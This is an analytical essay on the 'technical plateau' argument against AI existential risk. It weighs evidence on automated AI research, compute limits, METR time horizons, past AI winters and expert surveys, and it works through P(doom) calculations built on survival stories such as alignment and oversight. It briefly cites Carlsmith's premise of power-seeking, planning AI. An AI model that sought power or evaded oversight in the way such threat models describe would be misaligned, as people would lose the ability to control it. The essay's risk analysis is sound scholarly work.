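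Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, is much more doubtful about the loop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. As an illustration, suppose that an advance made without AI's help is worth 1 unit, and that the better AI it leads to adds a further 0.2 units, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. If each step returned 0.1 of the one before, the total would be about 1.11. A loop this weak would add 11% to 25% to progress and then fade out.

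But Naam doesn't expect a plateau. He expects AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology has, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. If he is right, AI won't outpace human researchers, but they will keep improving it.

### Would a shortage of compute stop automated researchers?

A million automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas on. Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is near zero, extra researchers are almost useless without extra chips.

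Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this number in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic calculation gave 2.58, which would allow an explosion on fixed hardware. When they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, which grow more expensive every year, the estimate fell to about zero. The same data can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work at full scale.

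Other evidence suggests that scale matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gain it could explain came from the change from LSTMs to transformers, and the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. An automated researcher with only a few chips might have tested the transformer, seen a modest improvement and moved on.

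A shortage of compute could therefore slow automated research a great deal, but it would cause a plateau only if it lasted, and AI might help to end it. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe wider loops in which AI also designs better chips and eventually helps build the factories and power stations. These loops would run more slowly than a software loop because construction takes time. They would also be harder to block permanently because they expand the resources that had been scarce.

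### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

Until recently this debate relied almost entirely on history and models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* gave figures from a company where AI agents already do much of the work. By mid-August the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents were working 3.1 hours for every hour of human labour, whereas before June they had worked fewer hours in total than people.

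OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Hours of work are an input, and they can grow much faster than discoveries. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had grown too. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of people's time. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

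OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

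METR's latest tests, which Kinniment and colleagues published in the same week, included work that depends on judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, so the judgement needed to choose one is hard to train through reinforcement learning. Of the possible bottlenecks, judgement seems the most likely to hold automated research back for a long time.

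There is also evidence that AI already speeds up progress at the leading companies. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the speedup, and it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

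In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check it. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public data allow a less dramatic reading. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's models with a single jump when the company introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and this fits the data quite well. A jump could come from just training a larger model, and a company can repeat it only by paying for a still larger one.

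Even a true doubling of research speed would not show that the loop can sustain itself, because a better tool can double the speed once without raising it further. An explosion would need the speed to keep rising as AI improves, and a year of data is too short to distinguish these cases. Still, the measured effect of AI on AI research is positive and probably large, which weakens the plateau argument because it gives developers another way around any shortage they meet.

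### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI's ability to work alone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to try it. It then runs the model on every task six times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%.

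A model with a two-hour horizon can be much more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The measure is least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for automated research. METR warned in May 2026 that its set of tasks could not give dependable results above 16 hours. When METR (2026) expanded the set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

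Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took 30, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024, so some of the rapid growth after that probably came from moving through the range where longer tasks were barely harder, but this can't explain the later rise to 12 hours.

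In his second essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that these tests give a badly misleading picture of real work. He compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google on agents' time horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time. Where METR had not measured a model, he estimated its horizon from its score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. For the same models, the test-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid takeoff, was more than 110 times too high for both companies.

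Naam's reconstruction of the test trend gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

METR would expect a large gap. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times are new to the work, like freelancers on their first day. A company's own researchers know the code and would be faster, so a job that takes them an hour might take METR's testers most of a day. METR has also found that AI systems succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Naam's data are therefore strong evidence against reading METR's chart as a forecast of when AI will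 do a researcher's job, a reading METR also advises against.

Naam's figure of 12 minutes may be too pessimistic as a measure of ability. One objection he lists is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks, perhaps because the idea behind the experiment is wrong, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible at every length, even a perfect agent would have an 80% horizon of zero. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their success falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. This suggests that many of the failures on short tasks have causes other than length, such as vague requests or missing background knowledge.

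Critics have also told Naam that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong basis for his estimates, and that Anthropic may be well ahead of the companies whose data he used. The index affects how large the gap looks, but OpenAI's internal figures would be just as low without it. The point about Anthropic is harder to assess. METR's findings at Anthropic are more favourable to automated research than anything OpenAI has published, but the evidence is secret, as Naam rightly complains. A comparison would also mean little unless OpenAI and Google counted tasks the same way as Anthropic.

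Noah Smith, who published Naam's first essay on his blog, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because AI is already improving so fast without an explosion. He seems right as far as a plateau is concerned. Naam's low figures describe how well AI does messy work now, and his data show it improving. If OpenAI's 80% horizon really is 12 minutes and doubled only once a year, it would pass a 40-hour working week in about eight years.

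## Would a stall last for thousands of years?

Progress could stop for a while even if AI does part of the research. For the plateau argument to work, though, the plateau would have to last for thousands of years, so Cappelen and colleagues reply that a lack of data or of the right design may matter less over millennia than over decades. Their reply assumes that better methods exist and that people will keep looking for them.

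Cappelen and colleagues hold other survival stories to the same standard. They point out that accidents might lead to a ban on AI research, much as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but that no such lesson has yet shaped a technology for a thousand years. They also argue that oversight of dangerous AI would have to be almost perfect, because small risks of failure add up over such a long time. A small yearly chance of a scientific breakthrough adds up in the same way.

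### Scenarios that end in 2030

In the OECD's stall scenario, the best AI systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Larger models and more reasoning training stop bringing gains, or investment falls sharply, and no innovation as important as the transformer comes along to restart progress. The OECD gave no probabilities, but it concluded from evidence up to October 2025 that it could not rule this scenario out.

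The literal version has since proved false. Between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and February 2026, the time horizon of the best models on METR's tasks grew about fivefold. A stall could still begin tomorrow, but it would now leave AI at a higher level. Each year of progress before a stall makes the stall less likely to keep AI below the danger level.

In a brief look beyond 2030, Bengio and colleagues report that some experts expect data, chips, capital and energy to become harder to obtain at the necessary scale. But researchers may also learn to use them more efficiently or find approaches that avoid the bottlenecks. GO-Science's "Slow Burn" scenario, in which progress slows after 2028, includes an outlook to 2040. In that outlook, developers keep searching for new designs, and a sudden breakthrough may catch institutions unprepared. None of these reports gives a reason to expect a permanent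 stall.

### The AI winters

AI research has been through "AI winters", periods when funding and confidence fell sharply. Popular histories list two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993. In *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) argue that the leading methods of both periods had run into mathematical limits. They don't claim that these limits caused the winters, since money, hardware and inflated promises also played a part.

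The best-known limit concerns the perceptron, an early neural network with a single layer. A simple one takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. Training adjusts the numbers w₁, w₂ and b. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about problems that such networks can't solve. The standard example is XOR, or "exclusive or", where the answer should be "yes" if exactly one input is 1. This requires

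- b < 0 (both inputs are 0, so the answer is "no");
- w₁ + b > 0 (only the first input is 1, so the answer is "yes");
- w₂ + b > 0 (only the second input is 1, so the answer is "yes");
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 (both inputs are 1, so the answer is "no").

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can make a single layer compute XOR.

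A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output is "yes" if the first unit fires and the second doesn't. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train networks with several layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error.

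Another limit affected programs that searched through possible sequences of actions. A chess player has about 35 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 80 turns, which gives 35⁸⁰, or roughly 10¹²³, sequences. The mathematician James Lighthill, who reviewed AI for a British research council in 1973, saw this "combinatorial explosion" as the field's central failing. Skipping sequences that can't affect the result reduces the number to 10⁶¹ at best, which is still far too many to search. IBM's Deep Blue nevertheless beat the world champion in 1997 by searching only a small part of the tree of possible moves and estimating how good the resulting positions were.

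Backpropagation then had its own problem. It passes corrections back through the network, multiplying them by some factor at each layer. If that factor is 0.25, a correction shrinks to about a millionth of its size after ten layers, so the early layers barely learn.

| Barrier | Year researchers described it | What got round it | Time it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single layer can't compute XOR | 1969 | Backpropagation (1986) | 17 years |
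| Search grows exponentially | 1973 | Partial search and estimates, in chess (1997) | 24 years |
| Corrections fade in deep networks | 1991 | Better starting weights, new types of unit and shortcuts between layers (2010–2016) | 19 to 25 years |

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar stress that researchers got round these barriers without removing them. A single layer still can't compute XOR, and the number of possible chess games hasn't changed. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network with just three units is NP-complete, so no known method is quick in every case. Companies now routinely train networks with billions of weights because the cases they meet in practice are not the worst ones, so even a mathematically certain limit can do little to stop progress.

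Experts at the time were poor judges of which obstacles would last. In 1988 Minsky and Papert predicted that networks trained by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that reduce the error, would fail to scale up. Today's language models are trained this way. Others were too optimistic. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected machines to be able to take over every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years.

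It is also unclear how far research stopped. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh disputes that the first winter happened. Between 1973 and mid-1978, supposedly its worst years, membership of a leading association of AI researchers grew from 1,241 to 3,500. Lighthill's review, which many people blame for the winter, was specifically meant to justify cuts to one laboratory in Edinburgh.

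Haigh does accept the second winter. His *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes it as a two-decade slump. In the 1980s companies had bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from interviews with specialists. These systems needed constant upkeep, which few companies could afford. By 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own. But work on neural networks continued under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", and it led to the revival of AI in the 2010s. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A stall would be permanent only if research failed in every country and under every name.

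Two winters are a small sample, however, and faster hardware helped end the second. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it grew about 3,000-fold between 1989 and 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest. Hardware may improve less during a future winter, since today's chip technology is closer to its physical limits.

### What happened to other technologies

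In its scenarios for AI, the OECD compares a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, slower progress to the discovery of antibiotics, continued progress to Moore's law, and acceleration to DNA sequencing, where new methods brought faster and faster gains between 2000 and 2020. Since every scenario has a precedent, we can't use these examples to predict which one AI will follow. It's more useful to ask why each technology stalled or kept improving.

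Heat engines, such as steam turbines, have a true ceiling. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that the most efficient engine possible depends only on two temperatures. In modern terms, the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T_cold / T_hot,

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 600°C and releases it at 27°C can never be more than 66% efficient. Nobody has beaten this limit in two hundred years, and physicists don't expect anyone to. But it restricts efficiency, not total power, so people can still build as many engines as they like. It also doesn't apply to fuel cells, which turn fuel into electricity without using heat as an intermediate step. And Carnot's theory gives a definite number, whereas no one has an equivalent formula for how capable AI can become.

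The speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, which the OECD attributes to physical limits such as the steep rise in drag near the speed of sound. Faster flight was still possible, but these limits made it expensive. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it used a great deal of fuel for about 100 seats, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise. Armed forces cared less about cost and noise, and they have flown supersonic aircraft since the 1950s. If AI stalled for similar reasons, the products that most people use might stop improving while a few governments kept building more powerful systems.

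In computer hardware, one method has taken over from another several times. Manufacturers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors, and then to circuits with many transistors on one piece of silicon. Around 2005, overheating kept them from raising clock speeds (the number of basic steps a chip takes each second) much further. They then made chips more powerful by having them do more calculations at once, which is how AI chips work.

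So far, AI's history has been most like that of chips. Transformers replaced LSTMs, and reinforcement learning brought large gains while the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly moved. A sceptic could object that chipmakers usually had the next technology in sight, whereas nobody knows whether there is one for AI. On that view, antibiotics are a better comparison. Discoveries slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones, and no new method has restored the old pace. But the incentives to develop antibiotics are also weak, because doctors hold new ones in reserve and companies earn little from them, whereas a more capable AI system could make its owner very rich.

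These technologies are at most about 300 years old, so they provide little evidence about a stall of several thousand years. Two much older problems come closer to that timescale. Ancient Greek mathematicians tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass. Everyone who tried failed, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that it is impossible. Alchemists spent well over a thousand years trying to turn other metals into gold. They also failed, because changing one element into another requires a nuclear reaction, and they had only chemical ones. In 1941, physicists used nuclear reactions to make gold from mercury. In 1500, nobody could have told from the failures which of the two problems was impossible.

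### The chance of a breakthrough per century

Even a small chance of a breakthrough in each century adds up over thousands of years. Nobody knows how likely a breakthrough would be during a stall, so the probabilities here are illustrative. If there were a 10% chance in each century that researchers would overcome the obstacle and AI would reach the danger level, the chance of the stall lasting 30 centuries would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the chance in each century were 1%, the stall would have about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of lasting that long.

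The obstacle might also be truly impassable. If q is the probability of that, the total chance that the stall lasts is

q + (1 − q)(1 − h)³⁰.

| Chance of a breakthrough per century (h) | Stall lasts one century, q = 5% | Stall lasts 30 centuries, q = 0 | Stall lasts 30 centuries, q = 5% | Stall lasts 30 centuries, q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 74% | 75% | 79% |
| 5% | 95% | 21% | 25% | 37% |
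| 10% | 91% | 4% | 9% | 23% |
| 50% | 53% | Almost 0% | 5% | 20% |

With q at 5% and h at 10%, the total chance that the stall lasts is about 9%, and more than half of that comes from the chance of an impassable barrier. Without such a barrier, the stall has an even chance of lasting only if h is about 2.3%, or roughly 1 in 4,300 each year. Expecting a plateau to last this long therefore mostly means expecting either an impassable barrier or extremely slow research.

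Uncertainty about h makes a long stall more likely than these figures suggest. If h is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the chance that a stall lasts 30 centuries is the average of 74% and 4%, or 39%. Using the average h, 5.5%, would give only 18%.

The chance of a breakthrough could also fall over time. If it were 10% in the first century and halved every century after that, the stall would have an 81% chance of lasting for ever, even if a breakthrough were always possible. Good ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad argues. But later researchers would also have better instruments, more computing power and help from whatever AI already existed, so such a steep fall would need a special explanation.

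Waiting would be a slow way to find out whether the barrier was impassable. Suppose the initial probability that it is impassable (q) is 5%, and the chance of a breakthrough each century if it is passable (h) is 10%. A thousand years without a breakthrough would then raise the probability of an impassable barrier only to 13%.

### Is the period too long?

Critics could object that such a long period makes the first premise, that AI will become extremely powerful, too easy to accept, because over thousands of years people may build almost anything that is possible. The premise would then imply very little about timing, since someone who accepts it could expect extremely powerful AI in 2030 or in 4500.

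The date matters for the second premise, that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. People in 4500 would have had many centuries to study weaker systems and might be much better at controlling AI. But a long period also gives any dangerous AI more time to cause a disaster, which is why Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight could work for millennia. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

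The plateau argument is stronger if we ask only about this century. The reply about decades and millennia is then much weaker, because an obstacle that lasts for decades could cover much of the time left. But it would take nearly four slumps in a row, each as long as the second AI winter, to fill the 74 years until 2100. The low values of h in the table are also hard to defend for this century, when companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and its capabilities may already be close to the danger level.

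A shorter stall would still be valuable. Cappelen and colleagues note that if every survival story will fail, we should want the disaster to come later. A stall of 100 years would not count as a technical plateau, but it would let most people alive today live out their lives.

### If civilisation or research collapsed

A stall could also last because people lost the ability to do the research. Advanced chips come from a few factories with suppliers all over the world, and a nuclear war or a severe pandemic could destroy that network. Societies have lost technologies for long periods before. More than 2,000 years ago, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device that predicted eclipses. No device of similar complexity survives from the following thousand years.

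Survivors of a modern collapse would probably have books, scrap metal and the knowledge that AI had once existed, but they might lack easily mined coal and oil. Getting from steam-powered factories to ChatGPT took about 240 years the first time. Three thousand years is long enough to do that twelve times, so a stall would last that long only if civilisation collapsed repeatedly or never recovered.

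A collapse that severe might amount to near-extinction, which doesn't count as survival. Cappelen and colleagues also advise readers who expect something other than AI to destroy humanity to subtract the probability of that from the probability of the survival stories.

Research could fade without any catastrophe. If people lost interest, the plateau would be partly cultural, and a later generation could start again. A shrinking population might have a more lasting effect. In a 2022 model by the economist Charles Jones, knowledge eventually stops growing if the population keeps falling, because fewer and fewer people are left to produce ideas. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year, all future research would equal only 100 years of work at the present level. If that much work had a 10% chance of producing a breakthrough, the stall would have a 90% chance of lasting forever.

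But if the whole population also fell by 1% a year, it would fall from eight billion to one person in about 2,300 years. The decline would have to stop for humanity to survive. If the population levelled off at 800 million and research fell in proportion, h would be about 1%, and the stall would have a 74% chance of lasting 30 centuries. This assumes that AI does none of the research, but copies of existing systems could keep working however few people there were. A population 90% smaller than today's for thousands of years would itself be close to near-extinction.

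## How probable is a permanent plateau, and how much safety does it add?

Cappelen and colleagues use their four survival stories to estimate P(doom), the probability that AI will destroy humanity. They compare the method to tossing up to four biased coins in a fixed order. The first coin represents a technical plateau, and the others represent a ban on research, alignment and oversight. If a coin lands heads, humanity survives and the tossing stops, but if all four land tails, humanity is destroyed.

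Let t be the probability of a technical plateau. Let c, a and o be the probabilities of a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, each on the assumption that all the earlier stories have failed. Then

P(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o).

Each factor is the chance that one story fails. The table caption in the paper's preprint leaves out the negations, so it multiplies the chances of success. With that formula, someone who thought every story 90% likely would get a 66% chance of doom. The paper's results use the right formula, and Grossi states it correctly.

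### Five imagined people

The paper applies the formula to the opinions of five imagined people. The fourth column of the table below, which is not from the paper, gives each person's P(doom) if they thought a technical plateau was impossible but kept their other opinions.

| Imagined person | Technical plateau (t) | Ban, alignment, oversight (c, a, o) | P(doom) if t were zero | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
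| Strong optimist | 90% | 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10%, 10%, 10% | 72.9% | 65.6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20%, 50%, 40% | 24% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30%, 20%, 10% | 50.4% | 47.9% |

The paper never gives its own estimate of t. It does say that the strong optimist's view is inappropriate, given the challenges facing each story, and that P(doom) is significant, "say at least 5%". It also describes a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance of being true. It puts this person's P(doom) between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

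The alignment fan's other three opinions leave a 24% chance of doom without a plateau. With t as the probability of a plateau, P(doom) is 21.6% if t is 10%, 12% if t is 50%, and 2.4% if t is 90%. Each increase of ten percentage points in t therefore lowers P(doom) by 2.4 points. For the pessimist, who expects the other stories to fail, the same increase lowers it by 7.3 points. For the strong optimist, it makes almost no difference, because the other three stories already bring P(doom) down to one in a thousand.

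To get P(doom) down to 5% through technical plateau alone, the alignment fan would have to raise t to 79%, the cultural plateau fan to 90% and the pessimist to 93%. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about both plateaus together. Someone who is 80% confident that one or the other will happen still sees a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep P(doom) at or below 5%, they must also be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then work, which is more than the 70% implied by the alignment fan's opinions.

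These calculations change t and hold the other values fixed, which is a little artificial. The values of c, a and o assume that the plateau has failed. That would surprise someone who was 90% sure of a plateau, because AI would have turned out to be much easier to build than they thought. They would need to ask whether a ban, alignment or oversight would still be as likely then, especially if everyone else had also been expecting a plateau.

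### Is 50% a neutral starting point?

Grossi shows that the moderate optimist's 50% is a less neutral choice than it looks for someone with no idea whether AI will plateau. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, so some oversight methods depend on alignment and would fail if it failed. If half of oversight's 50% chance of working comes from such methods, the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed is only 25%. P(doom) then rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%, although the person has learned nothing new about AI and has only described the possibilities in more detail.

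For a technical plateau to keep humanity safe, the barrier has to exist, lie below the danger level and last for thousands of years. A person who gave each of these conditions a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier ones held, would get 12.5% for the plateau as a whole. That estimate is no better founded than giving the whole plateau a 50% chance, since both numbers come from ignorance. A useful estimate needs evidence about the barrier, such as the chance of a breakthrough in each century.

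### Survival stories that nobody has thought of

Dung doubts that the four stories cover every way of surviving. If they don't, the product of the four failure probabilities is only an upper bound on P(doom). Dung argues that adding a fifth story called "anything else" doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have no concrete idea of.

Dung also points out that a scenario can fit one of the four definitions and still not affect the estimate, because the person making the estimate never thought of it. For example, if some unknown fact about intelligence will stop AI at a safe level, that counts as a technical plateau, but anyone who considered only familiar limits, such as data and chips, would have set t too low.

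Dung's solution is to combine two methods. The older method adds up the probabilities of particular ways AI could destroy humanity. It gives a lower bound because it can miss some of them. If this lower bound exceeded the other method's upper bound, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong, so each method can be used to check the other.

In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party. You list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and estimate the chance of each. The friend could stay away for a reason that isn't on the list, but that would be unusual.

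The comparison is helpful, but people know why guests miss parties because they have seen it happen many times, and nobody has yet seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI. Critics of the paper have already found one plausible addition, the story about rival AIs that hold one another in check. So the overestimate may be larger than Cappelen and colleagues think.

Grossi goes further and argues that the unknown stories make it impossible to give P(doom) any number or range. If the moderate optimist gives unknown stories a 50% chance of saving humanity, P(doom) halves from 6.25% to about 3.1%. But if there are four separate unknown stories, each with a 50% chance, P(doom) is 0.39%. Grossi says we have no sensible basis for choosing between these figures without knowing how many unknown stories there are.

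This is a strong objection to quoting P(doom) to three decimal places, but it matters less for estimating how much a plateau helps. If unknown stories have some fixed chance of saving humanity when the other four fail, they multiply the whole product by the same factor whatever t is. A 50% chance of a plateau therefore still halves the risk, even if nobody can say what the original risk was.

### What have experts been asked?

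No major survey has asked AI researchers how likely it is that scientific barriers will keep AI below a dangerous level for thousands of years. The closest question dates from 2012 and 2013, when Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) asked experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

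Of the 170 respondents, 4.1% said that the probability would never reach 50%, and 16.5% said that it would never reach 90%. About one expert in six therefore saw at least a 10% chance that such machines would never exist. Respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so many of these answers probably reflected doubts about the science. But the survey is older than today's language models, and a machine as good as a typical worker may be above or below the danger level.

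Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, even though the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. Opinions that depend so much on wording are a poor guide to the next few thousand years. Both questions were also about timing, which invites people to think about how fast progress will be rather than whether it has a limit.

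Grace and colleagues also asked about the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one version of the question, which covered extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, across several versions, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

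These answers combine all the survival stories, so we can't work out t from them. A researcher with the alignment fan's opinions about the other stories would answer 5% if they put t at 79%. A researcher who thought a plateau only 10% likely, but was 94% sure that one of the other stories would work, could give the same answer.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI uses the older method that Dung describes. Its first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at some powerful activity, such as science or military strategy, and that also makes plans and understands what it would gain from power. Carlsmith gave this premise a 65% probability. The remaining 35% covers more than a permanent plateau, because it includes futures in which such systems arrive after 2070 and futures with very capable AI that doesn't make plans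 of its own but that terrorists could still use.

Most researchers in the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling would produce AGI (cited in Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). But the question was about one family of methods, so a researcher could share that doubt and still expect AGI within ten years from a different method.

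The most useful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports forecasts made in April and May by a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The panel used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercial system that could outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

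The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, experts thought there was a 50% chance it would come by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The remaining 20% covers much more than a technical plateau. AGI might not exist in 2100 because governments had banned it, because a war had stopped research, or because it would arrive later, in 2110 for example. It might also exist but cost too much, or the panel might disagree about whether a system qualified. The experts' dates imply that the remaining probability falls from about 40% in 2065 to 20% in 2100, so it halves in 35 years. If it kept halving at that rate, less than 1% would be left by 2260. If the whole 20% came from an impassable barrier, that 20% would never shrink. The survey results fit both possibilities.

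They do limit what the median expert can consistently believe. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance by 2100 can't give more than 20% to "AGI never arrives". To agree with the moderate optimist that a technical plateau is 50% likely, this expert would have to think AGI might well exist for thousands of years without being powerful enough to destroy humanity. That is hard to believe of a system that could outperform most professionals and that people could copy millions of times.

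Forecasters' recent record also suggests that their dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, the panel's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time on METR's tests, but METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey had even closed. This record is a reason to move some of the 20% from "after 2100" to "before", although it is evidence about the speed of progress, and AI could improve quickly right up to a ceiling.

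Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. Few of those who did can be relying on technical limits to stop it soon, though some may be worried about harms AI could do well before it threatened humanity's survival.

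### What should someone who expects a plateau do?

If safety researchers knew that a technical plateau was coming, they could set aside the risk of extinction and work on lesser harms. One of these is what Cappelen and colleagues call enfeeblement, in which people lose abilities because they rely on machines.

A plateau just below the level at which AI could threaten humanity would not prevent smaller disasters, so work on preventing them would still be important. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

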